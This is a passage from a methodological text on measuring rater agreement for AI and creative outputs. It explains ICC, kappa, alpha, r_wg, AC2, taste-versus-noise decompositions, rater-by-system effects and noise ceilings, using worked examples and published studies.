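Kappas and alphas, being on different scales, need a separate list.

| Work | Source | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writing in four tasks | Feng and colleagues | Kappa | 0.71 |
| Creative and logical tasks, after selection | Hou and colleagues | Kappa, some weighted | 0.40 to 0.66 |
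| Passages from books by models | Shetty and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.17 |
| Product proposals | Huang and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.03 |

The two tables show how widely the results for open-ended work vary, but they can't show that it is scored less consistently than objective work, because neither includes an objective task. The evidence for that comes from the examinations, where Holmes and colleagues used one design for every subject and measured disagreement in marks.

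These figures don't support a ranking of the kinds of work. Reflective narratives have higher reliability than poems, but medical educators scored the narratives with a rubric, and the poems' judges had none. The coefficients for the Persian texts and the product proposals measure agreement, so differences in severity lower them. Lin's 0.87 applies to averages over a dozen scores per student. No study in the first table reports how much its items differed in a way that would let a reader compare all the studies on equal terms.

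The figures also don't establish that people agree less about AI writing than about human writing. Most of the low figures come from studies involving AI, but the students who rated human poems agreed about as little as the raters of Persian texts. A proper test would give the same raters both kinds of text and report the variance components for each. Modarres and colleagues had suitable data but published only the average across the two kinds.

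The tables are most useful for judging whether a new result is unusual. If a team gets a single-rater consistency ICC of 0.3 for poems, its raters agreed about as well as the experts in 2008, and the team has no particular reason to suspect carelessness. An ICC of 0.8 would be surprising enough to check. The set may have included some very bad poems, the raters may have discussed their scores first, or the software may have reported the reliability of the raters' average score instead of a single rater's.

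## Finding out why raters disagree about creative work

A single-rater ICC of 0.3 for a set of poems may mean that the raters were careless, that careful raters had different tastes, or that careful raters with similar tastes scored poems of nearly equal merit. The coefficient is the same in each case, so an analyst has to look for the cause elsewhere in the data.

| Possible cause | Sign in the data | Evidence against it |
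|---|---|---|
| Items too alike in quality | Low item variance, with rating errors no larger than usual | Items differ widely in quality |
| Rater severity | Raters' averages differ on the same items | Agreement and consistency ICCs are nearly equal |
| Private taste | Raters repeat their own scores but don't match one another's | Raters don't repeat their own scores |
| Different criteria | Raters fall into groups that agree internally | Agreement is just as low on each separate criterion |
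| Instability within a rater | Raters contradict their own earlier scores | Repeat scores match closely |
| Vague instructions | Disagreements cluster at one criterion or one boundary between scores | Raters explain the rule alike and still differ |
| Coarse scale or bunched scores | Most scores fall on one or two points | Scores spread over many points |

Several of these usually act together, so the practical aim is to find the largest.

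### Items too alike in quality

Suppose the error variance in a study is 0.5. If the items have a variance of 2.0, the ICC is 2.0 / 2.5, or 0.80. With an item variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, even though the raters differ by just as much. Koo and Li list a lack of variability among the subjects as one reason for a low ICC, alongside real disagreement.

This matters more as language models improve. Early chat models wrote some stories that became incoherent halfway through, and almost any rater could tell those from the good ones. If every model in a comparison writes competently, raters no longer have those easy cases to agree on. An organiser who repeats an evaluation with the same raters and newer models could see the ICC fall from 0.80 to 0.33 and wrongly conclude that the raters had become careless.

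The lower figure is still correct for the new stories. Two thirds of the variance in their scores is noise, even though the same raters would score a more mixed set reliably. The narrow range of quality explains the low ICC, but it doesn't make the scores any more useful for picking the best of these stories.

To judge the raters themselves, an analyst needs a measure that leaves item variance out. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical size of the rating error in one item's score, in points on the scale. It is the square root of the error variance, so it is 0.71 points for both sets of stories. A reader who has only a published ICC and the standard deviation (SD) of the individual ratings can calculate it as

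$$\text{standard error of measurement} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}}$$

For the mean of *k* independent raters, it shrinks by the square root of *k*, so four raters would bring 0.71 down to 0.35.

In the invented example at the start, the standard error is about 0.25 points for the arithmetic answers and 1.0 for the poems, counting differences in rater severity as error. The raters were therefore about four times as far apart on the poems, regardless of how much the items themselves varied.

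The standard error also has weaknesses. It depends on the length of the scale, so a value of 0.5 is small on a ten-point scale and large on a three-point one. It also shrinks when scores cluster near the top of the scale, because on a five-point scale, for example, raters who want to give a 5 or higher all have to give a 5.

The spread of the items' average scores includes rating error, so it can't replace the estimated item variance. With three raters, the averages for the similar stories would have a variance of 0.25 + 0.5/3 = 0.42, and 40 per cent of that would be rating error.

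### What r_wg and AC2 can hide

Researchers often get low ICCs or kappas for good model outputs even though their raters rarely differ by more than a point. Some report other coefficients that stay high in this situation.

The *within-group agreement index*, r_wg, compares the raters' scores for one item with what they would look like if the raters did not agree at all:

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the scores for the item}}{\text{variance expected without agreement}}$$

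The analyst then averages over the items. Versions of the index differ in how much variance they treat as no agreement. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest variance possible, which on a five-point scale occurs when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. For two raters, a difference of one point then gives an r_wg of 0.94, and two points gives 0.75.

Alam and colleagues built a benchmark for automatic scoring of generated text, with 8,617 items including answers, translations, summaries, headlines and paraphrases. Two annotators rated each item on four five-point scales, such as clarity and faithfulness to the source. Alam and colleagues take the overall r_wg of 0.84 as a sign that the annotations are reliable.

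But the average score was 4.33. Two raters who never read the texts and gave a 5 half the time, a 4 a third of the time and a 3 otherwise would also average 4.33. Their r_wg would be 0.93, or 0.86 if the analyst forgot to adjust the maximum variance for having only two raters. The real annotators may have told good texts from bad ones very well, but an r_wg of 0.84 is no evidence that they did, because the index has no term for differences between items.

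Agreement, as measured by r_wg, was lowest for paraphrases, at 0.73. Alam and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing is more subjective. But paraphrases also had the lowest average score, 3.84, and r_wg and the average score have a correlation of 0.87 across the benchmark's six sources of text. Part of the pattern may therefore be a ceiling effect, because scores have less room to differ near the top of the scale.

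The statistician Kilem Gwet's *AC1* and *AC2* correct for chance agreement differently from kappa. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, AC1 is for unordered categories and AC2 is for ordered ones, with weights that count near misses as partial agreement. Both address the *kappa paradox*, in which kappa is low even though raters agree on most items, because nearly all the items fall into one category.

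The two raters from the first section, who each passed 90 answers in 100 at random without reading them, had 82 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of passes. With *p* at 0.9, that gives 18 per cent, so their AC1 is still (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.78.

According to *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), AC1 and AC2 assume that raters do not guess when they are certain of a common category. If both raters pass an answer because it plainly deserves to pass, their agreement is not luck, and kappa's correction for chance wrongly discounts it. The assumption is often reasonable, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

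In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used AC2 to check a system that uses the language model DeepSeek V3 to split Italian tax-court decisions into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently rated 28 of these issues on nine five-point scales. Average scores ranged from 4.3 to 5.0, and AC2 was never below 0.93.

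For the form of the summaries, AC2 was 0.98 and kappa was −0.11. A reader can work out from the published averages and agreement rates that one expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two, and every other score was a 5. No summary received a 4 from both experts. If they had assigned their 4s at random, there would have been no overlap about 73 per cent of the time, so the scores provide almost no evidence about whether the experts could recognise a weaker summary.

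Piccioli and colleagues publish the kappas in an appendix and defend AC2 by arguing that kappa is unstable when nearly all the scores are the same. They are right, and AC2 supports their conclusion that both experts thought well of the system's output. It would not support using the experts' scores to find the worst summaries. Kappa was a respectable 0.48 on the scale for how general the issue was, where scores varied more.

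Other recent evaluations show a similar gap between AC2 and kappa or alpha. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored three models' output for German fact-checks from 0 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.16 over six criteria and AC2 averaged 0.76, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of scores and the small variance between items. For the stories in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.41 and AC2 from 0.55 to 0.76. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry questions, reports AC2 because its quality ratings also fall in a narrow range, averaging about 4.5 out of 5.

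When AC2 or r_wg is high but the ICC is low, the raters usually gave similar scores to everything. Those scores can show that the outputs are acceptable, but not which of them are better.

### Coarse scales and strict raters

Bunched scores can also lower an ICC when the items do differ and the raters can see the differences. Suppose two raters' impressions of a set of poems are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.50. If each rater can record only whether a poem is above or below average, the correlation between their recorded scores falls to 0.33, because two categories leave out most of the detail in their impressions. If they can only pass or fail each poem, and each rater passes nine in ten, it falls to 0.25.

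A count of how often each rater used each score will show whether raters are using the whole scale. Adding points to the scale helps only if raters use them. In the tax-court study, both experts gave a 5 to all 28 descriptions of the outcome, so those scores had no variance and an ICC can't be calculated for them.

Differences in rater severity are the easiest cause of disagreement to recognise in a crossed design, because they make the agreement ICC lower than the consistency ICC, as they did for Huang and colleagues' product proposals.

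### Separating taste from noise

Separating lasting preferences from random error requires each rater to score the same items again after a delay. A lasting preference affects both sets of scores, while random error makes a rater's two scores for an item differ.

In 2006, Johannes Hönekopp used this approach to measure how far people share a taste in faces. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) describes the method and applies it to paintings. *Shared taste* is the variance between items, since an item gets a high average only if many people like it. *Private taste* is the variance of the rater-by-item interaction. Hönekopp's *beholder index* is private taste divided by the sum of the two, so a value above 0.5 means that judgments of beauty depend more on private taste than on shared taste. A second version also counts severity as private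 taste, because a person who gives high scores may really like everything more.

Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgements of faces. Leder and colleagues asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and to rate them again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste, with these results.

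| Share of the variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (items) | 16% | 45% |
| Private taste (interaction) | 46% | 26% |
| Rater severity | 13% | 10% |
| Random error | 23% | 18% |
| Differences between sessions | 2% | 1% |
| **Beholder index** | **0.74** | **0.36** |

In a single session, the residual for the paintings was about 70 per cent, and about two thirds of that was preference that lasted at least a week. Each student's two sets of scores for the paintings correlated at 0.71 on average, while different students' scores correlated at only about 0.2. Without the second session, an analyst could have mistaken the lasting preference for inattention.

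The components also show how much agreement could improve if students rated more carefully. If every student had been perfectly consistent, the correlation between two students would have risen from about 0.19 to only about 0.26 for the paintings, and from about 0.50 to 0.64 for faces. Training people to concentrate would do little for a study of abstract art, because most of the disagreement there is stable.

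The other half of the women rated the pictures by how much they thought other people would like them. The beholder index fell from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings and from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces. Asking raters to set their own taste aside had a small effect, perhaps because they had little idea what other people like in abstract art. Leder and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals for the components or the indices, so differences this small may be due to chance.

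The range of quality affects this method too. Hönekopp warned that a set of similar items can make private taste look more important than it is, because shared taste can be detected only when people like some items more than others. Leder and colleagues therefore tested their pictures beforehand and chose ones that varied in appeal. The same readers would probably produce a higher beholder index for 100 stories by equally good models than for a mixed collection.

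Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared five kinds of picture. People largely agreed about faces and natural landscapes but had individual preferences for artworks and for the interiors and exteriors of buildings. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors, and again agreed more about the landscapes. They were equally consistent with themselves on both, so the lower agreement about buildings reflected differences in taste rather than noise in the ratings.

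The pattern also appeared without rating scales, so it was not just a matter of how people use them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), participants pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite pictures on the screen, and their key presses showed the most shared taste for faces and very little for art and architecture. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter in similar ways to most people's daily lives, while responses to art depend more on individual experience.

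Agreement also depends on what people are asked about an item. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) found that shared variance was greater than private variance for qualities people can see directly, such as masculinity, but less than private variance for complex ones, such as trustworthiness. Shared variance also increased when the faces were more diverse. An earlier version of the paper found more shared variance with yes-or-no answers than with a scale of many points, although the published abstract doesn't mention this. A coarse scale can raise or lower agreement, because it discards detail but also gives people fewer ways to use the scale differently.

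None of these experiments used writing. They make it plausible that much of the disagreement about poems comes from lasting differences in taste, but to show this, a study would need to have raters score the same poems twice. Raters may remember a striking poem and the score they gave it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. A long delay between ratings and a large set of poems reduce this risk.

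If raters can't reproduce their own scores, their disagreement with each other is not evidence that their tastes differ. They may be tired, the instructions may be unclear, or the items may give them nothing to judge, as when people rate the beauty of randomly coloured grids.

### Raters who weigh different things

Repeat ratings can show that a disagreement lasts, but not why the raters disagree. Suppose two raters agree that one poem deserves a 5 for originality and a 2 for craft, and that another deserves a 2 and a 5. If one rater gives originality 80 per cent of the weight in the overall score, the poems get 4.4 and 2.6, but if the other gives craft 80 per cent, they get 2.6 and 4.4. The raters rank the poems in opposite orders even though they agree on the originality and craft of each.

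Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, looked for this kind of disagreement on a large scale. They had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers let them grade in their own way to find out how educated people differ when nobody tells them what to value.

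The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, close to the single-rater ICC of 0.33 for the ten experts who rated poems in Kaufman and colleagues' study. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 per cent received at least seven of the nine possible grades.

That last figure is famous, but it grows with the number of readers, as do the ranges in Starch and Elliott's studies. If grades had an overall standard deviation of two points and a correlation of 0.31 between readers, the grades for a single paper would have a standard deviation of about 1.7. The highest and lowest of 53 such grades would typically be seven or eight points apart.

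Diederich and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found a substantial core of agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. More than half the variability in the grades was still random or peculiar to one reader. The readers' professions did not neatly explain the disagreement, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

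Groups like these can appear by chance. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, ran a similar analysis earlier with 20 readers and 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groups, which they said might be accidental. With 38 essays, a correlation near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.15, so some readers will seem to belong together by luck. With 300 papers, the standard error is about 0.05, so the five schools are less likely to be due to chance. A typical study of AI writing has three to five raters, which is too few to find such groups.

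Averaging the grades hides the differences between the schools. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean grade of all 53 readers would have a reliability of about 0.96, but it would blend five standards in proportions that depend on which readers the researchers happened to recruit.

In smaller studies, a simpler check is to score each criterion separately. If raters agree well on originality and craft but poorly on overall quality, they are probably weighing the criteria differently. In Modarres and colleagues' study, however, raters of the short Persian texts agreed about as little on the separate criteria as on overall creativity.

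### Vague instructions

Raters may also disagree because they understood the task differently. In the data this looks like private taste, since a rater who misreads a rule will usually misread it the same way next week. Repeat ratings therefore can't separate misunderstanding from taste, but looking at where raters disagree often can.

In the tax-court study, one expert found 47 legal issues in 20 judgments, and the other found 37, all of which were also on the first expert's list. This suggests that the experts set different thresholds for what counts as a separate issue. If they had disagreed about what matters in a judgment, each would have listed some issues that the other left out. They differed even though they had already worked through 20 other judgments to develop their guidelines. They agreed almost completely on which legal sources were relevant to an issue, which is a more clear-cut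 question.

Overlapping categories cause a similar problem. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, asked 24 linguistics students to classify sentences from TED talks as expressing an emotion, judging a person's behaviour or evaluating a thing. The students trained for a semester with written guidelines but did not reach high agreement. The categories are hard to keep apart because the same words can fit more than one. For example, calling a lecture brilliant praises both the lecture and the lecturer. Agreement may also have suffered because the students lacked time to discuss their disagreements and none was a native speaker of English.

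An analyst can check whether a scoring criterion is vague by asking raters to explain the scores on which they differed most. If one rater took "original" to mean unlike other poems and another took it to mean personal, a better definition might bring their scores closer. If both give the same definition and still disagree about the poem, rewriting the instructions is unlikely to help.

### Whether disagreement is error

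The ICC treats differences in taste as error, along with carelessness and misunderstanding. Some researchers think this is a mistake when the task is creative. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Agreement is overrated* (2019), in which Amidei, Piwek and Willis argue that low agreement need not mean the data are unreliable. Raters may disagree because they interpret language differently, which no amount of training would change. Amidei and colleagues recommend reporting correlations alongside agreement coefficients.

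Measuring agreement with correlations removes the effect of differences in raters' severity, but not of differences in their taste. The correlations were low both between Diederich's readers (0.31) and between viewers of abstract paintings (0.2).

Hirota and colleagues argue that pooled scores can be the wrong target. They collected about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. The experts used a detailed rubric with six criteria, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. In language processing and materials chemistry, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.28 to 0.48 and was mostly near zero.

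Some of this may come from a restricted range. Experts scored most criteria only for ideas that had met a minimum standard for specificity, and in some cases for technical validity too, which removed the weakest ideas. But screening can't explain the alphas of 0.06 and 0.04 for specificity, which every expert scored first. The rubric's wording doesn't explain everything either. One level of the innovativeness scale describes "a use case I hadn't thought of", which depends on the expert's own knowledge, yet innovativeness had some of the highest alphas.

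Hirota and colleagues argue that the disagreement is structured rather than random, partly because the experts agreed better on which ideas were above average. They measured this with the Jaccard similarity, the number of ideas that both experts selected divided by the number that at least one selected. This comparison is weak because a Jaccard similarity higher than alpha doesn't by itself show better agreement. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33 and an alpha of about 0.

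Their experiment with language models as judges is more persuasive. One kind of judge saw only the rubric. An "aggregate" judge also saw examples scored by several other experts, and a "personalized" judge saw examples scored by the expert whose scores it had to predict. The examples came from different patents. With only the rubric, the judges' agreement with the experts was near zero on many criteria. The personalized judges came closest to the expert on most criteria. With GPT-5 mini, for instance, alpha for the need a product would meet was 0.40 for the personalized judge and 0.19 for the aggregate one.

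This shows that the experts had scoring habits that carried over from one idea to another, which would not happen if their scores were random. Some of those habits were probably just a matter of how strictly each expert scored. Hirota and colleagues describe an idea for customising medical-records software that the expert and the personalized judge both scored 2 for innovativeness, while the aggregate judge scored it 4. The two judges described the idea in much the same way, but the personalized judge applied a stricter standard.

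Differences in severity don't fully explain the disagreement, because the personalized judges also did better when each expert's scores were compared only with that expert's other scores. On average, they picked out 62 per cent of the ideas in an expert's top half, compared with 58 per cent for the aggregate judges and 50 per cent expected by chance. The advantage is small, though, and the aggregate judges did better on two of the six criteria. Repeat scores from the same experts would have shown more directly how much of the disagreement was lasting.

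The experiment also can't show that personalized judges are better in general, because it tested every judge on how well it predicted one expert, which is the task the personalized judge was built for. A company that wants to know what a particular investor will think of an idea should use that investor's past scores. To know how experts in general will receive the idea, it needs the experts' average score, and the experiment did not test which judge predicts the average of a new group of experts.

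Researchers who treat disagreement as information must still decide whose opinions the average should describe. Suppose 60 per cent of readers love experimental poems and give one a 5, while the other 40 per cent give it a 2. Its mean score is 3.8. If the proportions were reversed, the mean would be 3.2. Both means are correct for their own readers, though neither matches any individual's opinion. Recruiting more readers from the same source would make either mean more precise but would not bring it closer to the other.

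A mean score therefore needs a stated population of readers, such as published poets, secondary-school teachers or subscribers to a magazine. Differences in taste add sampling error to an estimate of that population's average opinion, and sampling more of its readers reduces this error. A researcher who wants to know what one reader will like needs to measure those differences. Random error helps with neither question, so researchers should show that the raters would disagree in the same way again before calling their disagreement informative.

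## Deciding what the scores of AI outputs support

People mostly use ratings of AI outputs to judge a single output, to compare systems, or to see whether the ratings correlate with something else, such as an automatic metric. The same scores can be too noisy for one of these uses and good enough for another, so a single ICC isn't enough to decide whether they are reliable enough for all three.

Suppose raters score outputs on a five-point scale, with these invented variance components.

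| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Items | 0.25 |
| Rater severity | 0.15 |
| Interaction and random error | 0.60 |

The total variance is 1.00, so the agreement ICC for one rater is 0.25. For the mean of three raters, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/3), or 0.50. Leaving out rater severity gives consistency ICCs of 0.29 for one rater and 0.56 for the mean of three.

### Judging one output

Suppose the outputs have an average true score of 3.0, and a team wants to publish only those with a true score of at least 3.5. Three raters give one output an average score of 4.0. The error variance of that average is (0.15 + 0.60)/3 = 0.25, so its standard error of measurement is 0.50 points.

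The output looks safely above the standard, but most outputs are close to 3.0. A 4.0 is therefore more likely to be a weaker output with generous raters than a stronger one with harsh raters. The best estimate of the true score shrinks the distance from the average by the ICC:

$$3.0 + 0.50 \times (4.0 - 3.0) = 3.5$$

If the effects follow normal distributions, the output has only an even chance of meeting the standard.

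Rater severity cancels out when the same three raters score two outputs and the team only wants to know which is better. Each mean has an error variance of 0.60/3 = 0.20. The difference between the two means has twice that variance, 0.40, and a typical error of √0.40, or 0.63 points. True differences between randomly chosen outputs have a variance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 and a typical size of 0.71 points, so the error is nearly as large as the differences the team is looking for.

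For two outputs picked at random, the one with the higher average is truly better with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}}{\pi}$$

where ρ is the consistency ICC of the averages and the angle is in radians. At 0.56, the probability is 77 per cent. It also depends on the gap. If raters give whole-number scores, the smallest possible gap between two three-rater averages is a third of a point, and the higher-scoring output is then better about 65 per cent of the time. With a gap of one point, this rises to 88 per cent.

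### Comparing two systems

Now suppose systems A and B each answer 100 different prompts, and the same three raters score all 200 outputs. Each system-level score has two sources of error that matter for the comparison:

- The prompts are a sample, and another 100 would have led to somewhat better or worse outputs. This contributes 0.25/100 = 0.0025 to the variance of the system's mean.
- The interaction and random error in the system's 300 ratings contribute 0.60/300 = 0.0020.

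Severity cancels, because the same raters scored both systems. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two systems' variances, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{2 \times (0.0025 + 0.0020)} = \sqrt{0.009} = 0.095$$

If system A scores 0.3 points higher than system B, the gap is more than three standard errors, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.11 to 0.49. Three raters who often misjudge which of two outputs is better can still show clearly which system is better on average.

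A comparison between two systems can become less precise even as the item-level ICC rises. If the item variance were 1.0, the single-rater ICC would rise from 0.25 to 0.57, because the outputs would be easier to tell apart. But the standard error of the difference would also rise, from 0.095 to 0.155, because the difference would depend more on which prompts each system happened to get. Giving both systems the same prompts reduces this problem, since a hard prompt then tends to lower both scores.

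Rater severity cancels out of the difference only if the same raters score both systems. If three other people had scored system B, severity would add 2 × 0.15/3 = 0.10 to the variance of the difference. The standard error would be 0.33, which is larger than the gap.

The reliability of real ratings can depend heavily on the level at which they are averaged. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models as judges in measuring AI across occupations, estimates the reliability of its human scores at 0.065 for tasks, 0.093 for occupations and 0.731 for "families", a broader grouping.

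Rankings of systems can also be stable when item scores are not. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), three model judges scored 1,023 pieces of work, and the ICC for their mean score ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 across criteria. A ranking based only on the items where the judges fully agreed correlated at 0.945 with the full ranking. The same three judges produced both rankings, which weakens this evidence, because any preference they shared for one system's style would appear in both.

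### Raters who favour different systems

The standard error of 0.095 assumes that a rater's likes and dislikes average out over many prompts. But AI systems have styles, so a rater who enjoys long answers may favour the wordier system on nearly every prompt. A rater's liking for a system that isn't explained by the rater's general severity or the system's average quality is called a *rater-by-system effect*.

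Let this effect have a variance of 0.03, which means that a rater typically scores a given system about 0.17 points higher or lower than other raters would lead one to expect. Averaging over three raters leaves 0.03/3 = 0.01 for each system, and the difference between two systems has 0.02. The number of prompts doesn't appear in this term, since each new prompt brings the same favouritism with it. The standard error becomes

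$$\sqrt{0.009 + 0.02} = 0.17$$

| Prompts per system | Standard error without the effect | Standard error with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.145 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.141 |

The gap of 0.3 is now less than two standard errors, and adding prompts can't bring the standard error below 0.141. In practice the evidence is weaker still, because the team has to estimate the variance of the effect. A simple way to account for this is to calculate A's lead over B separately for each rater and test whether the mean of the three leads differs from zero. With three raters the test has only two degrees of freedom, so the mean lead must be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 per cent level, instead of the usual 1.96.

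Using more raters would lower the standard error, even with the same total of 600 ratings. If ten raters each scored 30 outputs from each system, the standard error would be about 0.12 instead of 0.17.

The item-level ICC gives almost no warning of the problem. Adding 0.03 to the variance lowers the single-rater figure only from 0.25 to 0.24.

For a comparison of many systems, one can calculate a *system-level reliability*, the share of variance in the systems' average scores that comes from real differences between them:

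$$\frac{V}{V + R/k + I/n + E/(nk)}$$

Here *V* is the variance between the systems' true averages, *R* is the rater-by-system variance, *n* is the number of prompts per system and *k* is the number of raters. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, three raters and 100 prompts give a system-level reliability of 0.83 without the rater-by-system effect and 0.61 with it. The item-level reliability of the three raters' mean score is about 0.5 in both cases.

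### Three raters and eight systems

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found a large rater-by-system effect in their own benchmark. Eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. In a crossed design, three fluent Bangla speakers each scored all eight models' emojis for 290 Bangla sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The agreement ICC was 0.12 for one rater and 0.28 for the mean of three.

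The usual analysis averages the raters' scores and compares the systems sentence by sentence. It showed significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated the raters as a sample from a wider population, none of the differences was significant.

The two analyses compare the differences between systems with different kinds of noise. The mean square between systems was 11.85 and the residual mean square was 0.64, so the systems appeared to differ far more than expected by chance. But the mean square for the rater-by-system effect was 20.25, so the raters disagreed about the systems more than the systems differed from one another. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one pair of raters and last with another.

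The rater-by-system variance estimated from the mean squares is (20.25 − 0.64)/290, or about 0.07, more than twice the figure in the invented example. With three raters, the standard error of the difference between two systems is at least 0.21 points. The best and worst of the eight systems were only 0.34 points apart.

Much of the effect came from a preference for more emojis. One rater's score rose by 0.33 points with each additional emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. Some systems regularly produced almost five emojis and others fewer than three, so the first rater's preference favored the systems that used more. When the comparison was limited to pairs of outputs with the same number of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

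Sadab and Sakhawat estimate the system-level reliability at 0.34 and calculate that it would take 27 raters to reach 0.80, but even 27 may be too few. Their estimate matches a calculation that treats all the variance in the systems' average scores, about 0.012, as real differences between the systems. With three raters, the rater-by-system effect alone would be expected to produce a variance of about 0.023. The data therefore don't show any difference between the systems that would hold for Bangla speakers in general, and the number of raters needed to rank the systems is unknown.

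This doesn't show that the systems are equally good either. Three raters are too few to estimate the variance of their disagreement well, as Sadab and Sakhawat acknowledge. The usual analysis would also be correct if only these three people's opinions mattered.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used simulations to measure the effect of ignoring which rater gave each rating. They resampled real ratings and compared a simulated model that matched human raters with a copy that had 30 per cent of its responses altered. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, but 0.045 when it kept the same raters across conversations. In a dataset of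 online comments rated in batches, keeping track of raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

A ranking of speech systems for Indian languages also depended heavily on the number of raters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports that the ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters, depending on how many systems were compared. Beyond a certain point, adding sentences narrowed the uncertainty in the scores but did little to stabilize the ranking.

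### Correlating ratings with something else

Noise in ratings also makes correlations smaller, an effect called *attenuation*. Write a mean rating as *X* = *T* + *e*, where *T* is the item's true score and *e* is rating error, and let *Y* be another measure, such as an automatic metric. If the error has nothing to do with *Y*, then *X* and *Y* have the same covariance as *T* and *Y*. But *X* is more spread out than *T*. By the definition of reliability, the standard deviation of *X* is that of *T* divided by √ρ. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

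$$r_{XY} = r_{TY} \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

For the three-rater means in the invented example, ρ is the consistency ICC, because the same raters score everything. It is 0.56, and its square root is 0.75. A metric that truly correlates at 0.60 with quality would correlate at about 0.45 (0.60 × 0.75) with the ratings. Noise in the metric would shrink the correlation further in the same way.

A perfect judge has a true correlation of 1, so its expected correlation with the ratings is √ρ, where ρ is the ratings' reliability. *SCRIBE* (2026) and other recent papers call this limit the *noise ceiling*. The originality scores in Modarres and colleagues' study of short Persian texts had a reliability of 0.395, which puts the ceiling at about 0.63. The seven language models tested as judges reached an average rank correlation of about 0.40 with those scores, which is a better result against that ceiling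 than it would be against a ceiling of 1.

But noise doesn't explain every low correlation. The attractiveness scores in the same study were just as reliable, at 0.399, yet the models' average correlation with them was only 0.07. The models seem to have missed whatever the raters agreed on.

The ceiling is as uncertain as the reliability it is calculated from. For the originality scores, the formula for consistency gives a reliability of roughly 0.25 to 0.51, which puts the ceiling between 0.50 and 0.72. The 0.395 also includes differences in rater severity as error, even though all five raters scored every text, so the ceiling for a correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.63.

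When reliability is very low, the ceiling is barely usable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* gives a ceiling of about 0.30 for its occupation scores and warns that this figure depends on assumptions about the error. The paper's interval for the underlying correlation gives ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40, so a judge with an observed correlation of 0.20 might be above the ceiling or only halfway to it.

A correlation can exceed the ceiling by chance in a small sample, or because the judge reproduces the lasting tastes of these particular raters, for instance after being trained on their scores. In the second case, its errors correlate with theirs, and the derivation of the ceiling no longer holds.

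A typical human rater falls well below the ceiling. In the invented example, one more rater would have an expected correlation of √(0.29 × 0.56), or 0.40, with the mean of the first three. A metric at 0.45 would therefore do slightly better than another rater, but still be well short of the 0.75 ceiling. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), fluency scores averaged over 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979. A perfect judge could therefore reach a correlation of 0.99 with those scores, but a single trained rater reached only about 0.6.

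Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without rating noise. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a system's predictions of how safe streets look correlated at 0.262 with people's average ratings. The ceiling was 0.737, so the corrected correlation is 0.262/0.737, or 0.355. The predictions are still poor after this correction.

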